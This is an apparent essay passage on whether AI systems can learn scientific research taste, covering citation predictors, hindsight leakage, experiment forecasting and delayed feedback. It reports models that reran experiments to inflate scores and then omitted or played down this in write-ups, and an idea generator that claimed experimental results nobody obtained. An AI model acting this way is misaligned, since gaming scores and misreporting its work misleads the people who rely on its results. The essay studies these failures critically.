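Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to predict a paper's impact from its research goal and idea. They used a language model to extract the goals and ideas from about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the findings. They divided each paper's citations by its age in years and trained the model to predict which of five levels the paper fell into, from less than a third of a citation a year to 40 or more.

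The model predicted the right level for 48.0% of the test papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for random guessing. It was at most one level off for 90.6% of them, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5.

Kale and colleagues argue that the pairwise judge may respond to popular topics, or to the way an abstract describes its results. Removing the results is an improvement, but their labels are more exposed to topic popularity, because they use the same five levels for all of computer science, while the judge is trained on pairs from the same narrow field. Each goal also comes from a single paper, so the model never sees two ideas for the same goal with different outcomes, and it could do well by learning which goals are popular. Giving it only the goals would show how much of the 48% comes from that.

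They also didn't split the training and test papers by date. Both sets come from 2010 to 2024, so the 48% shows how well the model fills in missing labels from a known period, not how well it predicts labels for later papers.

### When the labels are too young

Kale and colleagues included papers only up to December 2024, to give each one time to collect citations, and counted the citations on 10 March 2026, when the newest papers were about fifteen months old. Dividing citations by age doesn't fully correct for differences in age, because papers don't collect citations at a steady rate. By the citation formula described earlier, the physics paper that eventually gets 499 citations has about 16 after fifteen months, or 12.6 a year, which puts it in the middle level. After ten years it has averaged 23 a year, which is one level higher. The newest labels are therefore early signals and have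 the same faults as other early signals.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* has the same problem in its test on papers from 2025. The team defines a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years, but they counted the citations on 22 July 2026, when the papers were between about seven and nineteen months old. They required one paper in each pair to have at least twice as many citations as the other, which removes close calls but not papers that are cited heavily at first and then rarely.

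The table compares the same physics paper with an invented one that catches on sooner (λ = 1.8, μ = 5.9, σ = 1).

| Years after publication | Slow paper | Fast paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 44 |
| 5 | 113 | 135 |
| 10 | 231 | 148 |
| Final total | 499 | 151 |

After one year this pair would meet the test's requirements, and a judge would be marked right for picking the fast paper. Nobody knows how many of the 904 pairs will reverse like this, but the reversals probably won't be random, because novel papers tend to start behind conventional ones. A judge that undervalued novelty would score no worse on this test and might score better.

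Older papers have much better labels. A paper from 2005 has had two decades to accumulate citations, so a model can learn from outcomes that a young scientist would wait half a career to see. The verdict lag no longer slows down learning, but it still limits how recent the lessons can be, because those outcomes come from choices people made in 2005. If a developer required ten years of citations today, the newest usable papers would be from 2016, the year before researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

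Developers could use old papers to estimate how early citation counts usually grow and then correct the labels for recent papers, much as the surrogate index does for job training. The correction would work only if papers on new topics gained citations the way papers on old topics did.

### Hindsight in the tests

A model can predict a paper's success without having taste if it has already read about that success. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls this *temporal knowledge leakage*, where a model asked to forecast from a past date recalls what happened afterwards. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't work, because it can't reliably identify when it learned something. Restricting its searches to older documents doesn't fully work either, because documents are often misdated.

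The safest remedy is to test the judge on papers that came out after its base model. That model, which has 30 billion parameters, came out on 30 July 2025. On 194 pairs of papers from September to December of that year, training raised the judge's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%, about as much as on the main test. The base model can't have read about those papers, so the judge did learn something that carries over to new work. But the papers were at most eleven months old when the team counted their citations. A test of this kind can't both rule out hindsight and use mature citation counts until the papers have had more time to be cited.

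Other tests handle hindsight less strictly. *IdeaScientist* (2026) tests how well models generate ideas and lets them search only papers from before January 2026. Its team also asked five models about ten later papers and found no reliable recall, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the models knew nothing about the other later papers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports signs of leakage in GPT-5.5.

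*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, by Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), tests how well models score 300 papers from 1996 to 2023 for research taste. It uses hindsight by design, since citations make up 29.5% of the correct score, the largest share. Another 10.1% comes from how large and international the team was. In some versions of the test, models can consult citation databases, and a model that looks up the citation count has much of the answer. Scoring papers this way could be useful for finding important old ones, but it is little evidence that a model can judge new ideas.

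Even without a leak, a model can rate a paper highly because it is famous rather than good. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) quizzed 17 fairly small language models about 549 computer science papers. The better the models remembered a paper, the more citations it tended to have, and recognizing its authors was the most predictive part of the quiz. The correlation was only 0.15, so memory explained about 2% of the variation in citation rank, though larger models may remember more.

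The judge isn't given authors' names, but its training labels still reflect who wrote each paper. If a dull paper from a famous group gets many citations, training rewards the judge for preferring it based on the title and abstract alone. To check for this, the team used 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist and the same quarter, and another 245 pairs in which both papers had very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge learned more than which authors or broad topics are popular.

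The judge may still have learned partly what attracts attention. After training on citations alone, it also became better at predicting which papers got more attention online (from 78.1% to 86.3%) and which got higher review scores at a machine-learning conference (from 76.8% to 88.5%). The team takes this as evidence that the judge learned something general about scientific value. That may be right, since good papers should do well on all three measures, but clear writing and a fashionable topic also raise all three.

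Abstracts give the judge another kind of hindsight, which no date cut-off removes. People write them after the research is done, so they often reveal whether the idea worked. When Ines chose between the additive and the cracking electrode, neither project had an abstract. The judge scored 83% at comparing finished papers, which is easier than choosing between projects.

### Ideas that nobody carried out

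Both teams then used their predictors to train models that generate ideas. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, the generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. The smaller trained judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. An idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so an idea that wins five gets 0.71. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce ideas like the winners.

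To test the generator, the team had three other language models vote on which of two ideas would get more citations. The models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter generator's idea to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. Most of this advantage did not come from learning citation outcomes, since the generator still won 73.0% of the time when the team used a judge that had never trained on citations. Citation training added 8.5 percentage points, or 12.5 when the team used starting papers from later in the year.

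Kale and colleagues rewarded their generator according to the impact their model predicted for each idea. Three OpenAI models then judged whether each idea was impactful compared with a real paper's idea for the same goal. By majority vote, the share of impactful ideas rose from 31% to 52%. All three judges ranked the trained generator first, but GPT-4.1 judged 82% of its ideas impactful and GPT-5.1 only 20%.

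Nobody carried out any of these ideas. One that Kale and colleagues present as a success was a system for detecting fake faces shown to a camera. The trained generator proposed several named modules and two training stages, and wrote that the system achieves state-of-the-art results on two benchmark datasets. There were no results, because nobody had built the system. The generator had learned to imitate highly cited papers, including their claims of experimental results.

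The reward may encourage this. The generator writes four ideas for the same goal, and training compares them only with each other, so the goal's popularity can't favor one over another. The ideas still differ in content and in how they sound, and a model trained without examples of ideas failing in practice may find it hard to separate the two. Si and colleagues found that even human experts tend to overrate AI-written ideas that nobody has carried out. An AI judge may make the same mistake, and a generator trained against it for thousands of rounds has many chances to find its weaknesses.

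The archive can't correct this because it contains only work that somebody chose to do and managed to publish, a problem known as selective labels. It provides less evidence about generated ideas that are more original.

It is easier to check whether other researchers later pursue an idea. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares models' forecasts with later papers on the same topic. But a vague forecast is more likely to match some later paper, and the model with the higher scores also made broader forecasts. The study recommends finalizing forecasts before the later papers are published, which again means waiting for the outcomes.

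### Predicting experiments instead of citations

Experimental results don't take years to mature. A benchmark score from last month is as complete as one from 2014, so a developer can use recent results as training labels.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* used pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and recorded which idea did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea did better, and let it search older papers. Every test pair included at least one idea from after 1 June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff. Training raised its accuracy from about 51% to 77% on 1,585 pairs. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy only from 45% to 54%, so a model may need to know a lot about recent research before it can learn much from the outcomes.

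On the 45 pairs where the human experts' majority vote did no better than chance, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time. The researchers then tested it on unpublished ideas that other people had carried out, where no leak was possible, and it was right on 21 of 33 pairs. That is encouraging, but tossing a coin would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on public leaderboards for language processing, it picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On leaderboards from other fields, with papers from 2024 onwards, the trained model and GPT-5 both scored 46%, and the best variant of the trained model scored 49%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so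 the trained model kept some skill but lost its advantage over GPT-5. One variant had also begun to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods do often win on leaderboards, but recency can't help anyone choose between two new ideas.

The best evidence that recorded outcomes improve judgement comes from *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper collected 2,653 records of machine-learning experiments in nine settings, such as training a small language model or speeding up an existing one. The researchers put the records in a model's prompt, without retraining it, and asked it to predict the effects of changes it hadn't seen. Across five settings, the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.51 to 0.77.

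In one of these settings, the weakest of 13 language models, when given the records, outranked the strongest model without them. Giving a model more time to reason raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records raised the correlation to 0.89, even with little reasoning. For this kind of judgement, seeing how earlier choices turned out mattered more than general ability or careful thought, which is the argument's opening premise about taste.

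Records from other settings helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, and could even mislead. A simple statistical method that looked for similar past experiments predicted that a new variant of an optimizer called Muon would improve a small language model, because such changes had helped elsewhere. The variant made the small model worse, since its standard setup already used Muon. The language model making the predictions got this right without any records. A learner can use an outcome only if it can tell which circumstances produced it, and here that required general knowledge.

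Current models can also predict some outcomes without any records. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose changes to programs for eight data-science competitions, then ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. The team estimated that running only its top-ranked change would capture about 70% of the gain from the best one. Whether a change would help or hurt may have been easier to predict than in ordinary research, because the team had asked for half of the changes to make the program worse.

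In all of these studies, someone else had chosen the goal. The models predicted which method would score higher on a benchmark, not whether the benchmark was worth improving. Predicting which method will score higher is the part of taste for which feedback was already fast.

Predictions are much less accurate in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments from papers that appeared after March 2025. The models answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

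The experts were better than the models at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they thought the result was. So even an expert who is no more accurate overall can save time by skipping experiments whose results she can foresee, while a researcher who relied on one of these models wouldn't know which experiments were safe to skip.

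## Whether AI gets new feedback any faster

A model can train on decades of recorded outcomes in a few days, but a new choice has no recorded outcome. If an AI agent proposes a new battery additive, someone still has to make it, age cells with it and find out whether manufacturers want it. The agent can do its own part very fast, but the full feedback won't arrive until the cells have aged and manufacturers have decided.

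### A thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents for ten years. Each agent finishes a project every month, and the verdict on it arrives five years later. By the formulas used earlier for human careers, the agents see 1,000 × (10 − 5) ÷ (1/12), or 60,000, outcomes but complete 10 ÷ (5 + 1/12), or just under two, revision rounds. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

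| Agents | Project length | Verdict lag | Outcomes seen in ten years | Revision rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 5 years | 60 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 5 years | 60,000 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 5 years | 1.8 million | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 1 year | 108,000 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 1 month | 119,000 | 60 |

Faster projects hardly add to the number of rounds, because the lag already takes up nearly all of each one.

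The extra outcomes are still very valuable. Ines would have to finish 1,370 projects to tell a 10% hit rate from a 15% one, which would take her about two thousand years. The company gets that many verdicts within two months of the first one. Two and a half years after the first verdict, it has enough to tell 10% from 11%. A large group of agents can therefore make comparisons that are too noisy for one researcher to make in a career.

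But the group gets no verdicts for the first five years, and by then its agents have started about 61,000 of their 120,000 projects. If they split those equally between a strategy with a 10% hit rate and one with a 20% hit rate, they would get about 3,000 fewer hits than if they had known from the start which was better. The company could run a small first batch and leave most of its agents idle until the verdicts came in, but few companies would wait that long.

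A variety of projects can make up for some of the missing rounds of feedback. Ravi needed one round to learn that his materials cost too much and another to learn that the cheap ones didn't fit the factories' machines. Among 61,000 projects, some materials would be both cheap and compatible, so the company could learn both lessons from the first round.

That works only if the agents try different things, and copies of the same model may not. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that answered without reasoning produced a narrow range of ideas. Reasoning models ranged more widely, but no model spontaneously proposed that an effect might not exist, which people do more freely. Even slight similarity makes the feedback less informative. If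 the outcomes of any two projects correlate at only 0.01, a month's thousand projects provide as much information about the average hit rate as 91 unrelated ones.

### Proofs, and what they are good for

The five-year lag is an assumption, and the real lag depends on the source of the feedback. In mathematics, some feedback comes almost immediately, because a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a formally written proof. An AI system can therefore try an argument, see it fail and try another without waiting for anyone. AI systems can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics.

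A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, object to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They regard solving problems as a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook, and a few became tools for the whole population decades or centuries later.

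Their objection resembles the problem with early signals. A solution used to be a good early signal of understanding because people could hardly reach one without new insight. If AI systems reach solutions in some other way, a solution may no longer be a good signal of understanding.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the objection to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have changed what they count as understanding before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, rests on thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He thinks it may take a whole community to interpret what an AI system produces, as it does with some human proofs. But a community takes time to do this, so feedback would still be delayed.

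Feedback comes fastest on famous problems, because mathematicians agreed long ago that those matter. No such agreement exists yet for a new question posed by an AI system.

### Experiments that run on computers

In machine learning, the speed of feedback depends largely on computing power. Anthropic attributes most progress in the field to tools and resources, which determine how fast researchers can run experiments and how many they can run at once. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system, and the model gets a new measurement after every attempt. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original code four times as fast.

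But researchers often use quick experiments in place of slower ones. Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. The agents learned quickly from small experiments, but larger ones showed that their result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

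AI could also shorten the verdict lag itself in this field. Much of the lag is the time other researchers take to try a new method. If those researchers were AI agents, they might try it within days, and a verdict that now takes two years might take a few weeks. But the agents that adopt a method may have the same blind spots as the agents that proposed it. Their adoption would then be weak evidence that the method is good, like the citations a famous scientist gets because others follow her into a topic.

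### A drug trial can't run faster than the disease

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it developed with generative AI. Phase 3 is the last large test before a company applies for approval. The company says this is the first Phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI.

The trial is due to enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China, according to the financial news site 金融界 (2026). Each patient receives either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors know which. The main outcome measured is how fast the patients' lung capacity declines.

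More computing can't shorten those 52 weeks, and enrolling more patients could do so only at great expense. If lung capacity declines steadily, the drug has a quarter as much effect on it after thirteen weeks as after a year. To detect that smaller effect just as reliably, the company would need sixteen times as many patients, or 5,120. Even then it wouldn't learn whether the benefit lasts, which is one reason for running a longer trial than the previous one. A simulation of the disease might eventually replace part of the trial, but its developers would first have to check it against real patients.

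### Where the time goes when AI speeds up the rest

Speeding up one part of a process has limited value if the other parts take as long as before. Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*. Ines waits 78 months for feedback, 18 to finish the project and 60 for the citations to come in. If AI made her project ten times as fast, she would still wait about 62 months, and even if it finished the project instantly, she would wait 60.

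Anthropic's staff now write so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck, and they have far more new ideas than they can pursue. Anthropic also warns that, in medicine, more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

Scientists in other fields report something similar. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and to checking results. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping less with laboratory work. In an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu says that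 the tasks AI does less well still hold back discovery.

A growing backlog also worsens the problem of selective labels. If a laboratory has twice as many ideas but tests the same number as before, it learns the outcomes for only half as large a share of its ideas. Choosing which ideas to test then matters more, but feedback on those choices arrives no faster. The surveyed scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, which would leave even fewer outcomes for riskier ones.

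### Choosing the next step

Some research choices do get feedback within hours. Anthropic tested its models on such choices using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. The researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed a model only the work before that moment and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

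At 129 such moments, the judge preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

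That second sample is biased in the researchers' favor. A fair comparison would use random moments, but the two figures allow a rough estimate of the result. If every moment were one of these two kinds, and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, it would beat the researchers overall only if detours made up more than 68% of the moments. They were probably much rarer than that. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same moments.

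The judge also had to guess what the models' steps would have led to, since only the researcher's choice had a known outcome. Ines has to guess in the same way how the cracking electrode would have fared. A suggestion that sounds sensible in hindsight might have failed for a reason nobody discovered.

The test also concerns decisions that get very quick feedback. A researcher usually knows within a day whether checking the network settings explained the crash, but not whether the training run was worth fixing. Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a chain of such decisions about what to do next, so an AI system that makes them well might eventually run a whole investigation. That would follow if good decisions at each step reliably produced a good project.

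### Good steps in a poor project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents may not be able to. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results.

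The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas. But both reviewers clearly rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours using small, weak experiments, then argued that no approach could work, even though it had about 110 hours left.

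Both agents had plenty of feedback. Each could have its draft reviewed by another AI model, and in fifteen rounds of revision none of these reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They corrected individual experiments well enough, but they never abandoned a failing approach and started again. They finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

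Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work. Some members of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the study. But a second run of one project, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced most of the failures, so those weren't specific to one model.

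Researchers at Epoch AI, an organization that studies AI progress, ran a test with a more definite target. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading. After the team excluded gains from repeated runs and adjusted for the method's slower training, 15% remained. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. (Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues, which may have held it back.)

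Both models also misused quick feedback. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept the best. If a useless method's scores typically vary by one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and more runs will make the method look even better. The models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores, but Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

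Two newer models had probably read about the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, and Fable 5.1 tried it but gave up after several discouraging experiments. Neither fully matched the original. Bad ideas were therefore only part of the difficulty, since a model could also execute a good idea poorly or abandon it too soon.

These results may not hold for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. Still, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that in November 2026 five models all fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges. The models had twelve hours and had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

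### One reward at the end of a long task

Developers could try to use reinforcement learning to train agents to manage whole projects better. The simplest method, also used to train the citation judge, scores each attempt only at the end and compares it with other attempts at the same task. A good choice in the first hour and a pointless one in the fortieth then get the same credit. Zhoutong (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for RL*, calls assigning credit from such rare rewards a notable hurdle in training models on complex tasks.

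The method can still work, because good choices appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, and useless choices appear equally often in both. But it needs many attempts to find the difference. Suppose a task has n independent yes-or-no decisions, the agent makes each at random, and each right answer adds one point to the final score. The other n − 1 decisions make the score vary, with a variance of (n − 1)/4. By the same standards as in the earlier comparison of research strategies, detecting the effect of one decision takes about

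attempts ≈ 7.84 × (n − 1)

The same attempts can be used to assess all the decisions at once, but the total work still grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

| Decisions in the task | Attempts needed | Decisions made in all the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 70 | about 700 |
| 100 | about 780 | about 78,000 |
| 1,000 | about 7,800 | about 7.8 million |

If the agent got a point immediately after each right answer, it could learn every decision from a single attempt.

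Training is even less efficient when success is rare. If an agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts and training compares eight attempts at a time, about 92% of the groups contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them.

More computers can run more attempts, but the final score for each attempt arrives no sooner. Standard methods learn from what the current version of the model does, so each change to the model requires new attempts. If training takes a thousand changes, one after another, it would last about six weeks with hour-long tasks, nineteen years with week-long projects, and five thousand years if the score were a verdict that arrived after five years. Developers can reuse older attempts to some extent, but these become less relevant as the model changes.

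Developers therefore look for ways to learn more from each attempt. In self-distillation, a model teaches itself by re-evaluating an attempt in light of feedback, such as an error message, to identify the parts it would now write differently. This gives separate guidance for each small piece of text instead of one score for the whole attempt, much as Ines learns more from a post-mortem than from knowing only that her additive failed. The human method in Epoch's test, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, works this way. It helps most when the feedback is informative, as error messages often are, rather than something like five years without citations, which explains very little.

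Another option is to replace the final verdict with an AI reviewer's opinion. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reviewer that reliably recognized good research could allow rapid progress, because agents could train against it. Their AI reviewers rejected both papers, but both were bad, so nobody could tell whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one.

### Does taste wear out?

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about exploration in AI, has proposed a model of research taste that explains why new experiments might remain necessary. He treats taste as a stock of experience that grows as a researcher or team observes experiments, directly or through other people's reports. It loses value as people forget and as research moves on from the cases they learned from. He multiplies taste by computing power, because doubling computing power doubles the number of experiments and doubling taste doubles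 the share that are useful.

Sourbut states the model in words, but a simple equation captures the main idea:

yearly change in taste = e × x − δ × S

Here S is the stock of taste, x is the number of experiments observed per year, e is how much taste the learner gains from each one, and δ is the share of the stock that loses its value each year. Taste stops growing when the gains equal the losses, at S = e × x / δ.

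If a laboratory runs ten times as many experiments and nothing else changes, its stock of taste eventually becomes ten times as large. But those experiments may also move the frontier ten times as fast. Taste then goes out of date ten times as fast (δ is ten times as large), and the final stock is no larger than before. In that case, a learner can improve only by getting more out of each experiment or by learning lessons that stay useful for longer. Sourbut expects the first to matter most.

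Feedback that arrives late loses the most value when a field is changing. If a lesson loses half its value every two years after the choice it concerns, then after ten years the 60,000 outcomes at the company with 1,000 agents are together worth about as much as 5,000 fresh ones, which is still far more than any person sees. If lessons lose half their value every year, the outcomes are worth about 500 fresh ones. If they lose half every six months, which a thousand busy agents might cause, the outcomes are worth about eight. Nobody has measured how fast taste loses value, and the case for or against the company depends heavily on that rate.

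The opposing view is that recorded experience and better reasoning can largely replace new experiments. Aschenbrenner's automated researchers, who read every paper and study every past experiment, would start with far more recorded experience than any person. Some evidence supports this view. Past experimental records greatly improved one model's predictions about similar experiments, and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the effects of many program changes before anyone ran them. Mathematicians have also found that an AI system can settle a hard question by reasoning alone when only a proof is needed.

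Recorded opinions can help too. Evans reports that a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings predicted them up to 27% better than leading models did and came close to the consistency of human reviewers. But the scientists favored ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. A model trained on their ratings learns those preferences along with their knowledge.

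Anthropic offers a different reason to think scarce feedback may not hold AI research back much. It argues that great new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, AI systems could speed up research considerably even if people still had to choose the direction. That may well be right for machine learning, where failures show up quickly. The argument applies less well to choosing a drug target, where discovering a failure may take a clinical trial.

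Sourbut accepts that reasoning improves the choice of experiments but thinks its benefits diminish quickly. Suppose an agent thinks up many proposals and runs the one it rates highest. If the proposals' true values follow a bell curve and the agent's ratings are perfect, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. A hundred times as much thinking only about doubles the gain. If the ratings correlate with the true values at only 0.3, the gains shrink to 0.46 and 0.97 standard deviations.

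Raising that correlation to 0.6 would double the gain from ten proposals. Without a higher correlation, doubling the gain would take about 600 proposals. An agent can do better than this calculation suggests, because it can improve a proposal instead of starting afresh each time, and it can run some experiments in a simulation if someone has built an accurate one. But better ratings depend largely on knowing how similar choices turned out, and records help less the more the new problem differs from the old ones. An agent that had read everything about lithium cells would probably still need results from sodium cells before it could rank Ines's projects well.
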